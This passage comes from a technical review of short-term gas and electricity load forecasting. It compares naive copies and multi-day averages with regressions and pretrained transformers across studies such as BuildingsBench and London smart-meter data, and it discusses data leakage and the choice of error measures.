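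The Italian study gives even more reason to doubt that old data causes the large errors. Fabbiani and colleagues also let the training data grow, from eight years for the 2015 test to ten for 2017. One of their models was ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, though the penalty here was too small to matter much. Its monthly MAPEs average about 4.5 per cent. Its inputs included the previous day's demand and heating degrees, which straighten out the bend at 18 °C. The Turkish error is about twelve times as large, which is too big a gap to explain by a whole country being easier to forecast than a province. So the Turkish result is better evidence against fitting one line to all seasons than against keeping old data.

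### Choosing the window length

Akpınar and Yumuşak then compared sliding windows of one to six weeks. Their abstract gives the MAPE for the four longest. The last column of the table is calculated for a hypothetical regression with eight inputs. It shows how much the regression's RMSE grows because it has to estimate its weights from so few days.

| Window | Training days | MAPE for 2012 | RMSE relative to a model with perfectly known weights |
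|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 21 | 11.8% | 1.35 |
| 4 weeks | 28 | 6.8% | 1.22 |
| 5 weeks | 35 | 7.2% | 1.17 |
| 6 weeks | 42 | 8.1% | 1.13 |

The calculation uses a standard result for regressions whose inputs follow a bell curve. With n training days, k inputs and noise of variance σ², the expected squared error on a new day is

σ² × (n + 1)(n − 2) / (n(n − k − 2))

With one week of data and eight inputs, the regression has more weights than days, so it has no unique solution. A longer window reduces the error from having too few days, but each added week reduces it by less. A longer window also includes older data, which in autumn or spring describe a season that is ending. The rise from 6.8 to 8.1 per cent is consistent with the effect of older data.

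By the formula, a drop in error from 11.8 to 6.8 per cent would take 16 or 17 inputs, not eight. Alternatively, a few wildly wrong forecasts could have raised the average error of the three-week window, for example when a cold snap took the temperature far outside the range of the previous three weeks.

The window length is a tuned setting, like the number of layers in a neural network, and a researcher has to choose it without looking at the test data. All four errors in the table are for 2012. If the length was also chosen using 2012 data, the 6.8 per cent is the lowest of several test scores and is probably a little too low. Suppose the windows of four, five and six weeks were equally accurate, and chance moved each score with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The best of the three would then look about 0.4 points better than it was, which is the whole gap between four weeks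 and five. Chance affects overlapping windows in similar ways, so the true bias would be smaller. This bias can't explain why three weeks did so much worse.

Choosing the window length on 2011 data and then testing only that length on 2012 data would avoid the bias. Which past reading to copy is also a setting, so it needs to be chosen on the 2011 data too. Four weeks isn't a general rule. A model that takes heating degrees as an input can make use of a longer history, while forecasts from a short window recover faster after a sudden change in demand.

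The neural network study by Akpınar, Adak and Yumuşak has a much more serious version of this problem. They trained well over a hundred networks on data from 2011 to 2013 and picked the one with the lowest MAPE on 2014, the test year. That network, whose only inputs were seven consecutive daily readings, with no temperature, had an error of 14.9 per cent. They also call this a sliding window, but they use the term only for cutting a series into training examples. The regulator's penalties start at errors of around 10 per cent, so on average the four-week regression would have stayed below that level and the network would not. The two papers tested different years, so these results don't show which method is better. It would have been useful to include a baseline that copies the reading from two days earlier, since the network had that reading among its inputs.

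### Yesterday's reading and tomorrow's temperature

A model based on temperature needs a weather forecast. If that forecast is off by ε degrees on a heating day, the model's error is a × ε, while the daily copy's error is a times the change in heating degrees since yesterday. Ignoring calendar effects and random variation, the model is more accurate than the daily copy only if the weather forecast is more accurate than assuming today will be as cold as yesterday.

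Fabbiani and colleagues measured how much these temperature errors matter. They trained and tested each model twice, once with the true temperatures and once with forecasts issued a day ahead. The RMSE of their neural network, the best of five models on that measure, rose from 3.65 to 4.04 million cubic metres a day. In squared terms, temperature errors caused about 18 per cent of the total. They also derived a formula for the part of the mean squared error that comes from the weather forecast:

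P(T < 18 °C) × a² × σ²

where σ² is now the variance of the temperature forecast's error. For 2015 to 2017, 63 per cent of days were below 18 °C, a was 10.56 million cubic metres per degree and σ² was 0.063. This gives 4.4, or an RMSE of 2.1 million cubic metres even for a model that is otherwise perfect.

That variance corresponds to a standard deviation of only 0.25 °C, for an average over northern Italy. Potočnik and Govekar report 1.68 °C for the forecasts that a Slovenian distributor used in the winter of 2008–2009, which were also almost a degree off on average. If the errors in Italy had that standard deviation, the formula would put the network's RMSE at about 14.5 million cubic metres, nearly all of it from the temperature forecasts. This overstates the effect, because the Slovenian figure is for a longer horizon and includes some faulty data, and because a model trained on poor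 temperature forecasts gives them less weight. Still, the 18 per cent applies to one unusually accurate set of forecasts. Testing the model with observed temperatures is a form of data leakage that removes this error altogether.

The Italian study doesn't include a copied reading among its baselines, but its figures are enough to estimate roughly how large the error of one would be. Dividing each month's MAE by its MAPE gives an average demand of about 190 million cubic metres a day in January and 30 million in July, and a standard deviation of around 60 million over the year. With a correlation of 0.988 from one day to the next, a forecast that copies the previous day's demand would have an RMSE of 60 × √0.024, or about 9 million cubic metres. The network's RMSE was 4.04 million, so its relative error would be a little under 0.5. By this estimate, the network beats the daily copy much more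 clearly than any model does in the two single homes.

Much of that gain seems to be available from copying the previous day's demand and adjusting it for the weather and the calendar. One of the five models, the torus model, first estimates demand from the season, the day of the week, holidays and heating degrees. It then multiplies yesterday's actual demand by the ratio of its estimate for today to its estimate for yesterday. Its RMSE was 4.60 million cubic metres, and in 2017 it beat the second-best model, a Gaussian process, with an RMSE of 3.96 against 4.07. The nearest-neighbour model, which averages the six or seven most similar days in the training data, had an RMSE of 8.11, the worst of the five.

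Results from the western half of Istanbul support the same conclusion. Yükseltan and colleagues modelled daily demand using yearly and weekly cycles and temperature, with a MAPE of 10.3 per cent. Adding the previous day's demand reduced it to 6.1 per cent. These are errors on the data used for fitting, but the full model did about as well when they forecast 2014, 2015 and 2016 one year at a time, with errors between 5.7 and 6.5 per cent.

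The benchmark predicted each day's demand using only demand on the three previous days, and had errors between 8.2 and 9.7 per cent. Its three weights add up to about 0.99 in every year, and the weight on the previous day is always above 1. It therefore behaves much like a forecast that repeats the previous day's demand and adds part of that day's change. Adding temperature and calendar variables reduces the error by a fifth to a third, but the model seems to have used observed temperatures, which would make its error lower than in a real forecast. The Istanbul series also includes industrial demand.

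### Single homes

All these series are totals for a city, a province or a country. *Forecasting residential heating and electricity demand with scalable, high-resolution, open-source models* (Lee and Drouin, 2026) instead uses hourly gas and electricity readings from single buildings in the Mid-Atlantic region of the United States. For each fuel, it takes 60,000 residential buildings with about a year of readings and keeps 15,000 of them for testing. Its neural network predicts a building's energy use from the building's size, its surroundings, the weather and the time. The network does not use the building's past readings, because the aim is to help grid planners estimate demand at any address.

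They compared it with two standard machine learning methods, random forests and gradient boosting, and with ResStock, a physical simulation of typical American homes. For ResStock, they matched each real building to a simulated one with a similar location, height and floor area. Errors are per hour, and one therm is 29.3 kWh.

| | Gas, RMSE (therms) | Gas, MAE (therms) | Electricity, RMSE (kWh) | Electricity, MAE (kWh) |
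|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.108 | 0.053 | 1.427 | 0.859 |
| Random forest | 0.111 | 0.058 | 1.454 | 0.862 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.112 | 0.059 | 1.473 | 0.892 |
| ResStock | 0.133 | 0.069 | 1.960 | 1.195 |

Lee and Drouin emphasise the network's improvement over ResStock, which is 18.8 per cent for gas and 27.6 per cent for electricity. The electricity figure comes from a version of the network with only ten inputs. The network's RMSE is only 2 to 3 per cent lower than the random forest's. ResStock is a weak baseline here because its developers built it to describe large groups of homes, not individual ones.

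Gas use was harder to model than electricity use. A home's electricity use rarely falls to zero, because the fridge and standby devices keep running, but a gas meter often records nothing for hours and then jumps when someone cooks. Lee and Drouin left out MAPE because of these zero readings.

Another of Lee and Drouin's results suggests that the network is less accurate because it ignores past readings. When they added up 2,500 buildings, each taken from a different time, the errors largely cancelled and the total gas use was off by 1.7 per cent. When all 2,500 came from the same hour, the total was off by 24.6 per cent. The buildings' errors in any given hour must therefore tend to be in the same direction, and Lee and Drouin point to the quality of the weather data as a cause. A recent reading would reveal part of this shared error, much as yesterday's demand did in Istanbul.

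Day-ahead tests on the gas use of a single home are rare. *Comparison of static and adaptive models for short-term residential natural gas forecasting* (Potočnik, Soldo and colleagues, 2014) compared linear models, neural networks and support vector regression on data from one house in Croatia and a local distribution company. One house can't show what is typical, and none of the gas studies described here reports the error from forecasting a single home's use by copying a past reading.

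The case for the daily copy in a gas-heated home therefore rests mainly on the heating-degree formula, which assumes that people heat their homes the same way every day. But people go away, change the thermostat and use the oven, and the copy repeats the effects of these irregularities along with those of yesterday's cold. Lee and Drouin's 15,000 test buildings would be enough to measure how much this matters, since the copy needs only the readings.

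## About 1,900 buildings: averaging the past week

A daily or weekly copy uses one past reading for each hour, so it repeats anything unusual about that reading. Averaging readings from the same hour over several days smooths out some of these irregularities. *BuildingsBench* (Emami, Sahu and Graf, 2023) compared copies and averages with large neural networks on 953 homes and 970 commercial buildings. In homes, the average over the past week had about a fifth less error than a copy and narrowly beat the best network not trained on that home's data. In commercial buildings, averaging made little difference, and the best network was clearly more accurate.

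### The buildings and the test

Emami and colleagues, of the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), combined seven public collections of electricity readings from 2007 to 2018. Nearly all the homes are in Britain, with 713 in London and 219 in Edinburgh. The other 21 are in Canada, the United States and France. The commercial buildings include 611 at four US sites. The other 359 are Portuguese customers that the researchers counted as commercial because their loads are much larger than a home's.

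Each forecast covers the next 24 hours and uses the previous 168 hourly readings, the calendar, and the building's type and location, but no weather data. The stride is also 24 hours.

The networks are transformers, the type of network behind large language models. Emami and colleagues pretrained them on Buildings-900K, a collection of simulated hourly energy use for 550,000 homes and 350,000 commercial buildings across the United States. They built the networks in three sizes, with about 3, 17 and 160 million weights, and made two versions of each. One version predicts a bell curve for each hour's load, and the other selects from 3,747 load levels. In the main test, the networks forecast the loads of real buildings without further training.

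The three baselines are a daily copy, a weekly copy and the average of the past seven readings at the same hour. The error measure is the normalised RMSE, the RMSE as a percentage of the building's mean load. At the French home, for example, the largest bell-curve transformer had an RMSE of 0.72 kWh on a mean load of about 1.08 kWh an hour, giving a normalised RMSE of 67 per cent. The table gives the median across buildings.

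| | Real homes | Real commercial buildings | Simulated homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily copy | 98.4% | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| Weekly copy | 99.8% | 19.4% | 74.1% |
| Seven-day average | 77.9% | 16.7% | 54.8% |
| Largest transformer, bell curve | 79.3% | 13.3% | 43.5% |
| Largest transformer, load levels | 95.3% | 14.5% | 44.3% |

In real homes, the bell-curve transformer has a relative error of 0.81 against the daily copy and 1.02 against the seven-day average, so it beats the copy but does slightly worse than the average. In commercial buildings it beats both baselines, with a relative error of 0.80 against the average. These are ratios of medians, so they don't show in how many buildings each method had the lower error.

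Model size mattered much more in homes than in commercial buildings. According to the leaderboard on NREL's *BuildingsBench* project page, the medium and small bell-curve transformers had errors of 92.6 and 102.3 per cent in homes, so the small one was less accurate than either baseline that copies past values. In commercial buildings, their errors were 13.3 and 14.0 per cent, close to the largest model's.

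On the simulated homes, which the networks had also never seen, the best transformer had a fifth less error than averaging the past week. Emami and colleagues explain that the simulated residents behave more predictably than real ones. Pretraining on more simulated buildings improved the forecasts for real commercial buildings, with diminishing returns, but made little difference for real homes, probably because the simulated residents' behavior is unrealistically regular.

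The method of converting the transformer's forecasts to kilowatt-hours may also help explain its narrow defeat in homes. The transformer predicts a bell curve on a transformed scale, and Emami and colleagues convert the centre of that curve back to kilowatt-hours. For skewed loads, this gives the median of the possible values, but the mean minimises the RMSE. If the possible loads follow a log-normal distribution (a common choice for skewed data) with a standard deviation of 70 per cent of the mean, forecasting the median raises the RMSE by about 3 per cent. The transformer lost by only 1.9 per cent, so forecasting the mean might have put it ahead.

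### Why an average beats a copy

Suppose a home's load at a given hour is a fixed value p, the same every day, plus random noise. The noise has variance σ² and is independent from one day to the next. A copy gets p right but carries the noise twice, as in the earlier formula for a copy with r = 0:

mean squared error of a copy = 2σ²

Averaging N past days leaves the noise in the new reading untouched but divides the variance of the copied noise by N:

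mean squared error of an N-day average = σ² + σ²/N = σ²(1 + 1/N)

Dividing the second by the first and taking the square root gives the relative error of the average:

RMSE of the average ÷ RMSE of the copy = √((1 + 1/N)/2)

| Days averaged | RMSE relative to a copy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.866 |
| 4 | 0.791 |
| 7 | 0.756 |
| 14 | 0.732 |
| 28 | 0.720 |
| No limit | 0.707 |

Averaging seven days achieves most of the possible gain. Even if the forecaster knew p exactly, the RMSE would still be 0.707 times the copy's, because averaging past readings can't remove the noise in the reading being forecast.

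In the 953 homes, the average's error was 0.79 times the daily copy's and 0.78 times the weekly copy's. That is close to the predicted 0.756, so most of the day-to-day variation at a given hour in these homes behaves like independent noise. The remaining gap is what one would expect if p sometimes changes. When a family goes on holiday and the load drops, the daily copy is wrong for one day. The average takes a week to adjust, and its squared errors over that week add up to 2.9 times the daily copy's. Emami and colleagues introduced some artificial changes of this kind by filling gaps of more than a week with zeros.

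The seven readings also give a measure of uncertainty. Emami and colleagues centered a bell curve on the average and set its width to the standard deviation of the seven readings. They scored it with the ranked probability score, which compares the whole predicted distribution with the actual reading and is lower for better forecasts. For homes, the average scored 0.063 and the transformer with the lowest RMSE scored 0.072.

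The average's bell curve could be improved further. With seven readings, the formula for its width gives a variance of 6σ²/7 on average, while the true variance of the forecast error is 8σ²/7, so the curve's standard deviation is about 13 per cent too small. Multiplying it by √(8/6), or about 1.15, would correct this, at least under the simple model.

### Weekends and drift in commercial buildings

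In commercial buildings, the average's error was only 2% lower than the daily copy's. An obvious reason is that many offices are nearly empty at weekends. Any seven consecutive days contain five weekdays and two weekend days, so the average is too low on working days and much too high at weekends.

But the daily copy also makes errors around weekends. Let D be the difference between weekday and weekend load. As with gas, the daily copy's errors on Saturdays and Mondays add 2D²/7 to its mean squared error. The average is off by 2D/7 on five days and 5D/7 on two, which adds 10D²/49, or about 30 per cent less. If weekends were the only source of error, the average's RMSE would be 0.85 times the daily copy's, so something else must have offset this gain.

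The likely cause is slow drift in the level of the load, for example as the weather warms or a term begins. Suppose the level takes a random step each day with variance q. The daily copy is one step out of date, the weekly copy seven, and the average somewhere in between. The contributions to the mean squared error are then:

| | Noise | Weekends | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily copy | 2σ² | 2D²/7 | q |
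| Weekly copy | 2σ² | 0 | 7q |
| Seven-day average | 8σ²/7 | 10D²/49 | 20q/7 |

The three baseline scores are enough to solve for the three unknowns. In commercial buildings, the noise has a standard deviation of about 7 per cent of the mean load, the weekend difference is 23 per cent and the daily drift is 6 per cent. Compared with the daily copy, averaging reduces the squared error from noise and weekends by 84 units but increases the error from drift by 75. In homes, the noise has a standard deviation of about 66 per cent of the mean load and accounts for 90 per cent of the daily copy's squared error, so averaging helps a lot.

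This calculation is rough, because three unknowns can usually be made to fit three numbers and the medians may come from different buildings. It still explains why the weekly copy was the worst baseline in real commercial buildings, even though it always copies from the same day of the week. In simulated commercial buildings, the weekly copy was the best baseline, with an error of 32.1 per cent, against 34.9 for the daily copy and 33.1 for the average.

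A fairer baseline for offices would average only days of the same type, using the last five weekdays to forecast a weekday and the last two weekend days to forecast a weekend day. It needs only the week of history that the networks received. With the values above, its error in commercial buildings would be about 14.1 per cent, compared with 16.7 for the plain average and 13.3 for the best transformer. In homes it would be about 79 per cent, slightly worse than the plain average. Emami and colleagues didn't try this baseline, so much of the transformer's lead in commercial buildings may come from distinguishing weekdays from weekends.

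### Averaging the same weekday

Another way to handle weekends is the same-weekday average, which forecasts Monday at 9 a.m. from the last N Mondays at 9 a.m. In *Hourly Short Term Load Forecasting for Residential Buildings and Energy Communities* (2025), Kychkin and Chasparis define both averages for the load at time t on day d:

N-day average: ŷ(d, t) = [y(d−1, t) + y(d−2, t) + … + y(d−N, t)] / N

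Same-weekday average: ŷ(d, t) = [y(d−7, t) + y(d−14, t) + … + y(d−7N, t)] / N

With N = 1, these are the daily and weekly copies. In *Feature Extraction for Day-ahead Electricity-Load Forecasting in Residential Buildings*, the same two researchers argue for matching weekdays on the grounds that a home's load depends on when its residents are in. However, averaging four Mondays requires data from as far back as four weeks. By the random-step formula, drift then contributes 13.1q, compared with 2.9q for the seven-day average.

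With the values estimated for homes, a four-week same-weekday average would have an error of about 88 per cent. That is better than the weekly copy's 99.8 but worse than the seven-day average's 77.9. The formula probably exaggerates the disadvantage, because real loads return towards their usual level when a cold week ends or people come back from holiday.

A small Austrian test points the same way. In *AI-Powered Predictions for Electricity Load in Prosumer Communities* (2024), Kychkin and Chasparis forecast the combined load of three residential buildings a day ahead, in steps of 15 minutes, throughout 2016. They divided each method's average RMSE by the mean load:

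| Method | RMSE ÷ mean load |
|---|---|
| Same-weekday average | 0.731 |
| Prophet (trend plus daily, weekly and holiday effects) | 0.667 |
| LSTM (a recurrent neural network) | 0.653 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 0.634 |
| N-day average | 0.621 |
| N-day average combined with autoregression | 0.543 |
| The same with a forecast of solar radiation | 0.532 |

The N-day average beat the neural network and the seasonal ARIMA model, and the same-weekday average came last of these seven. Kychkin and Chasparis combined the N-day average with autoregression, which forecasts each 15-minute step from the steps just before it. They estimated the weight on each part from past data, and the combination had 13 per cent less error than the average alone. Three buildings in one town are too few to establish a general ranking, but the result suggests that an average is a good input for a model as well as a good baseline.

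Weekly averaging can still work well for larger groups. On the low-voltage feeders in Bracknell, averaging the same hour over past weeks clearly beat the weekly copy. The best choice depends on how much of a load's variation is noise, how different its weekends are and how quickly its level changes. A forecaster can find it by comparing a few of these averages on earlier data.

### Six months of readings from each building

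One week of history is too little to fit a model to a building. In a second test, Emami and colleagues gave the models the first six months of readings from each of 100 randomly chosen homes and 100 randomly chosen commercial buildings, and tested day-ahead forecasts on the next six months. They trained the pretrained transformers further on the first five months and used the sixth to decide when to stop.

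| | Homes | Commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Daily copy | 98.4% | 16.5% |
| Weekly copy | 100.2% | 18.9% |
| Seven-day average | 78.5% | 16.8% |
| LightGBM | 80.1% | 16.0% |
| Linear regression | 90.0% | 25.2% |
| Recurrent neural network | 96.8% | 41.8% |
| Transformer, no pretraining | 93.0% | 37.2% |
| Transformer, pretrained only | 79.4% | 13.0% |
| Transformer, pretrained and fine-tuned | 77.2% | 13.0% |

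The transformers in the table are the largest of those that predict a bell curve. LightGBM, a widely used method that adds up many small decision trees, did slightly worse than the average in homes and slightly better in commercial buildings. The other models without pretraining did better than the copies but worse than the average in homes, and worse than every baseline in commercial buildings.

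A shortage of training data explains much of this. Six months provide only about 180 daily examples. The linear regression predicts each hour of the next day from all 168 hourly readings of the past week, so it must estimate nearly as many weights for each hour as it has examples. Three weeks of data was too little for the Turkish gas regression for the same reason. The seven-day average is also a linear regression of this kind, but its weights are fixed in advance at 1/7 for the seven readings at the same hour and zero for the other 161, so it has nothing to estimate. In commercial buildings, the fitted regression had one and a half times the average's error, even though it could have fitted the same weights.

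Fine-tuning brought the pretrained transformer's median error in homes below that of the past-week average, but only by 1.3 percentage points, or 1.7 per cent of the average's error. With 100 homes, a difference that small could easily be due to the sample. Fine-tuning reduced the transformer's own error in 68 per cent of the homes, but that comparison doesn't involve the average. The fine-tuned transformer and the average tied on the ranked probability score, at 0.057.

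If the noise is independent from day to day, there is little room for a larger improvement. With the σ estimated above, even a forecaster who knew the home's daily pattern, weekend habits and current level would have an error of about 66 per cent. Reducing the error further would require information about the noise itself, such as whether the residents plan to be out or when the car will charge.

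### Smooth forecasts and missed peaks

A low RMSE doesn't make the average useful for every purpose. Averaging seven days smooths out the sharp peaks in a home's real load. Network operators and battery owners care most about those peaks, and the usual error measures may favour the average precisely because it doesn't predict them.

In an invented example, a home runs an oven every evening that uses 2 kWh in a single hour, equally often at 6, 7, 8 or 9 p.m., and nothing else varies. A forecast that copies an earlier day gets the hour right one day in four and incurs the double penalty for a mistimed peak on the other three. The average over many days predicts 0.5 kWh in each of the four hours.

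| Forecast of the oven | Expected squared error per day | Expected absolute error per day | Highest hour in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 6.0 | 3.0 kWh | 2.0 kWh |
| Long average | 3.0 | 3.0 kWh | 0.5 kWh |
| Always zero | 4.0 | 2.0 kWh | 0 kWh |

The average halves the copy's squared error, so its RMSE is 0.707 times the copy's, which is again the limit. But it predicts a peak only a quarter as high as the real one and never shows the oven's use as a single event. The forecast with the lowest mean absolute error (MAE) predicts no cooking at all. Forecasters who judge household models only by MAE could therefore choose one that leaves out the peaks.

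*A new error measure for forecasts of household-level, high resolution electrical energy* (Haben, Ward and colleagues, 2014) proposes an error measure that does not penalize small mistakes in timing. Before calculating the error, it rearranges the forecast values to match the actual readings as closely as possible, moving no value by more than a set limit. In the example, allowing shifts of one hour lowers the copy's expected squared error from 6 to 3, the same as the average's, and allowing two hours lowers it to 1. The average's error doesn't change because its four values are equal.

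They tried the measure on ten weeks of half-hourly readings from each of 600 British homes. They forecast the last week one day at a time and allowed shifts of up to an hour and a half. To give more weight to missed peaks, they raised the errors to the fourth power instead of squaring them. They tested three forecasts. The first was flat, at the home's average load over the past seven days, and the second was the weekly copy. The third averaged past weeks after lining up their peaks with the same rearranging step, so that averaging didn't blur the peaks.

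| Homes out of 600 | Weekly copy | Aligned average |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the flat forecast without shifts | 105 | 360 |
| Better only when shifts are allowed | 270 | 208 |
| No better either way | 225 | 32 |

Without shifts, the weekly copy scored worse than a flat line in 495 homes, even though a flat line gives no information about when the residents use electricity. When shifts were allowed, the weekly copy scored better in 270 of those homes. This is strong evidence that relying on the usual measures can lead to rejecting forecasts with useful information about peaks.

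It is much weaker evidence for choosing copies over averages. The weekly copy beat the aligned average in 30 homes without shifts and in only 46 with them, so forgiving the copy's timing mistakes changed the winner in few homes. But unlike the plain seven-day average, the aligned average could draw on up to nine earlier weeks, and it kept its peaks sharp by the same kind of rearrangement that the error measure rewards. Haben and colleagues didn't test a plain hourly average, which might have done worse.

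The right measure depends on what the forecast is for. A supplier that buys electricity for thousands of homes needs their expected total, and the sum of the homes' averages estimates it well because their ovens come on at different times. For someone planning when to charge and discharge a home battery, a forecast that puts a peak half an hour late may be nearly as good as one that puts it at the right time, while a forecast without a peak is no help. The limit on time shifts should then reflect how long charging or discharging can be delayed. In a presentation on comparing forecasts, Houben cites the meteorologist Murphy's view that forecasts gain value only by influencing decisions. For a battery, the most direct test would be to operate it using each forecast and compare the savings.

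### Newer results on the benchmark

In June 2024, the leaderboard on NREL's project page still listed only the models and baselines from the original study. The seven-day average ranked first for homes among the methods not trained on the test buildings.

Version 2.0.0 of the benchmark adds outdoor temperatures for every building, which Emami and colleagues had suggested as a way to improve the forecasts for homes. However, *Running the Benchmark*, from the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR, formerly NREL), explains that the models receive the temperatures recorded on the day they are forecasting, not a weather forecast. This is data leakage, so a model that beats the average with this input might not do so in practice. The advantage should be smaller for British homes with gas heating than for homes that heat or cool with electricity.

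Newer studies of pretrained models use other data, and some also find that simple methods perform well. In *Can Time-Series Foundation Models Perform Building Energy Management Tasks?*, Mulayim, Quan and colleagues (2025) conclude that pretrained models may still forecast less accurately than statistical models fitted at the time of the forecast. *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Short-Term Household Electricity Load Forecasting* (2024) includes both a last-value forecast and a seasonal average with a 24-hour cycle, which together make a harder test than the last value alone.

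*RESCAST-100K* (2026) sets a task for homes similar to that of BuildingsBench, predicting the next day from four days of 15-minute readings. It compares recurrent networks, transformers and other neural networks, but does not test copies or averages. Four days are too few for a weekly copy but enough for a four-day average, which would have 21 per cent less error than a daily copy according to the formula for independent noise.

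## London households: how much history a trained model needs

In *BuildingsBench*, most of the models that learned from six months of a home's readings were still less accurate than a seven-day average. Moosbrugger, Seiler and colleagues (2025), in *Load Forecasting for Households and Energy Communities*, varied the amount of training data from two months to fifteen. For groups of 50 London homes, their neural networks were less accurate than a weekly copy with six months of data or less, and more accurate with nine or more. They conclude that a new group of homes should start with the copy and switch to a network after about nine months. The six months before their test contained no winter, so the result may depend on which months were in the training data as well as on how many.

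### The crossover for 50 homes

The data are smart-meter readings from 4,500 London homes between July 2012 and February 2014. Moosbrugger and colleagues drew random groups of 1, 2, 10, 50 and 100 homes, twenty of each size, and added up the loads in each group. The groups represent energy communities, whose members share local generation or a battery. At midnight each model forecast the next 24 hourly loads. The test ran from October to December 2013.

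The three trained models were an LSTM, a newer variant called xLSTM and a Transformer, each with about 5,000 weights. A simpler fourth model, nearest neighbours, averages the loads from the 40 most similar past hours, giving the closest matches more weight. All four received the same inputs: the hour, the weekday, the day of the year, the previous day's weather, and the loads one, two and three weeks earlier.

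The table gives the MAE as a percentage of mean load for groups of 50 homes. The weekly copy's error is 12.8 per cent in every row because it needs only one week of readings. The last column shows results for networks first trained on synthetic German load profiles, which are standard curves for typical customers.

| Training data | Months covered | Nearest neighbours | Three networks | Three networks, pretrained |
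|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | August–September 2013 | 15.8 | 18.1–19.1 | 14.9–18.2 |
| 4 months | June–September 2013 | 15.8 | 16.3–17.3 | 15.2–17.6 |
| 6 months | April–September 2013 | 16.4 | 14.4–14.8 | 13.5–15.1 |
| 9 months | January–September 2013 | 12.6 | 11.4–11.6 | 11.2–11.6 |
| 12 months | October 2012–September 2013 | 11.2 | 10.8–10.9 | 10.8–11.2 |
| 15 months | July 2012–September 2013 | 11.2 | 10.8–11.0 | 10.8–11.0 |

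With twelve months of data, the networks have a relative error of about 0.85 against the copy. With only two months of real data, pretraining reduced their error by two percentage points on average, mostly because the LSTM's error fell from 18.4 to 14.9 per cent. With a full year, pretraining no longer helped.

### Six months without a winter

All the training periods end on 30 September. The six-month period starts in April and the nine-month period in January, so each step down the table adds both more days and a different part of the year.

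The nearest-neighbour results suggest that the season the training data cover matters a great deal. The error rises slightly when the data grow from two months to six. It then drops from 16.4 to 12.6 per cent when the data also include January to March, and to 11.2 per cent with the previous autumn added. Adding three more months, from the summer of 2012, makes almost no difference.

This pattern arises because a nearest-neighbour forecast is an average of past loads, so it can't exceed the highest load in the training data. Between April and September the sun never sets in London before about 6.40 p.m., but from late October it is dark before the daily peak at around 6 p.m. Training data from only spring and summer therefore contain no examples of that peak with the lights on.

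The networks' results are harder to interpret. Their error falls by about one percentage point for each extra month of training data up to nine months, with no sudden drop when the data starts to include winter. Networks can predict loads outside the range of their training data, though not reliably. When they are trained on six months of data, their day-of-year input also takes values in the test that did not occur in training.

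A shortage of examples seems an unlikely explanation on its own, because a Transformer with about 200 weights did as well as one with 5,000 when both had a year of data. Six months contain nearly 4,400 hourly readings, although neighbouring hours are too similar to count as separate evidence. Moosbrugger and colleagues didn't test such small networks on short histories.

The networks trained on a full year of data may also have received twice as many weight updates as those trained on six months. Each network went through its data 100 times, with an update after every batch of 256 examples. If one example is one day, six months fit into one batch and twelve months need two.

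In a further test, Moosbrugger and colleagues forecast each quarter of 2013 with models trained on the other three. The Transformer beat the copy in every quarter, with relative errors of 0.83 to 0.88. Each model still had nine months of training data, but none had to forecast winter from summer alone. For the first three quarters, the training data included later months, which Moosbrugger and colleagues acknowledge is data leakage.

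*Short-Term Density Forecasting of Low-Voltage Load using Bernstein-Polynomial Normalizing Flows* (2022), another smart-meter study, also gives evidence that season matters. Its models forecast homes they had not been trained on, during the training period, better than they forecast the training homes at later dates. Weather and holidays shared by all the homes may explain some of this advantage, but knowing the time of year clearly mattered more than knowing a particular home's habits. Adding homes to the training data stopped helping at about 1,100.

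A new community might therefore be able to use a model trained on winter readings from other households. In *An Empirical Benchmark of Deep Time-Series Models for Smart Meter Energy Forecasting*, networks trained on most of a year of pooled data from 560 London homes forecast individual homes a day ahead. The best network had an MAE 11 per cent lower than repeating the previous day's readings, even though each forecast used only the previous 24 hours of readings as input. Longer inputs improved the forecasts, but only slightly beyond about a week.

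### An average of past weeks

The weekly copy is a weak baseline for models that receive the loads from the past three weeks, because they can learn to average those loads. By the formula for independent noise, an average of three has 18 per cent less error than a copy. The networks' advantage with a full year of data was about 15 per cent. Averaging may therefore account for much of what the networks learned, but Moosbrugger and colleagues didn't test a plain average.

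The Bracknell feeders are a close comparison, since the residential ones serve 45 homes on average and the test ran from 1 October to 22 November 2015. Haben and colleagues found that a four-week average had an MAE 13 per cent lower than the weekly copy's on these feeders. If the same reduction held in London, the four-week average would have an error of about 11.2 per cent, close to that of the networks with a year of data. A new community could start using this average after a month.

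The best Bracknell model starts from an average weekly profile and corrects it using the load's recent departures from that profile. The London inputs may have lacked this recent information. Moosbrugger and colleagues left out the previous day's load because loads from earlier weeks had a higher correlation with the target. But an input with a lower correlation can still add information, and the previous day's load would show a change in level since the week before.

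Even a full year of readings has limits, because it contains each season only once. When Haben and colleagues added temperature forecasts to a model with no yearly cycle, its MAPE rose from 14.7 to 20.2 per cent. The MAPE of a similar model with a yearly cycle rose only from 14.6 to 15.4 per cent. They explain that the first model used temperature as a stand-in for the time of year. With only one year of readings, the effects of temperature and season are hard to separate.

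### Separating season from amount

The London data are long enough to compare training periods of almost equal length from different seasons. Each model would forecast October to December 2013, as before.

| Training data | Days | Includes October–December? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2013 | 92 | No |
| October–December 2012 | 92 | Yes |
| Every fourth day, October 2012–September 2013 | 91 | Yes, but only about 23 days |
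| October 2012–September 2013 | 365 | Yes |

If the season of the training data matters more than the amount, 92 days from the previous autumn should beat 92 days from the summer, even though the autumn data are a year old. They might also beat the six months from April to September. If the amount matters more, both sets of 92 days should do badly, and so should the thinned year. The networks should make the same number of weight adjustments in every case, so that training time doesn't also vary.

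A second test would use sliding windows. Moosbrugger and colleagues fitted each model once, on data up to the end of September. The models kept receiving recent loads as inputs, but their weights stayed fixed, so in December they still relied on relationships learned from data up to September. By then, the weekly copy was repeating December readings. The Turkish gas regression did well with only four weeks of data because its window moved with the season.

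For London, a researcher could refit the models at the start of every month from January 2013 to February 2014, using sliding windows of two, four and six months. The six-month model for December would learn from June to November, including five weeks after the clocks went back. If six months is too little data, the networks' errors should exceed the copy's by a similar margin all year. If the missing winter caused the larger errors, the gap should be widest when the test month least resembles the training window. The researcher could add a twelve-month window from July 2013. All the models, the copy and a three-week average should be tested on the same days.

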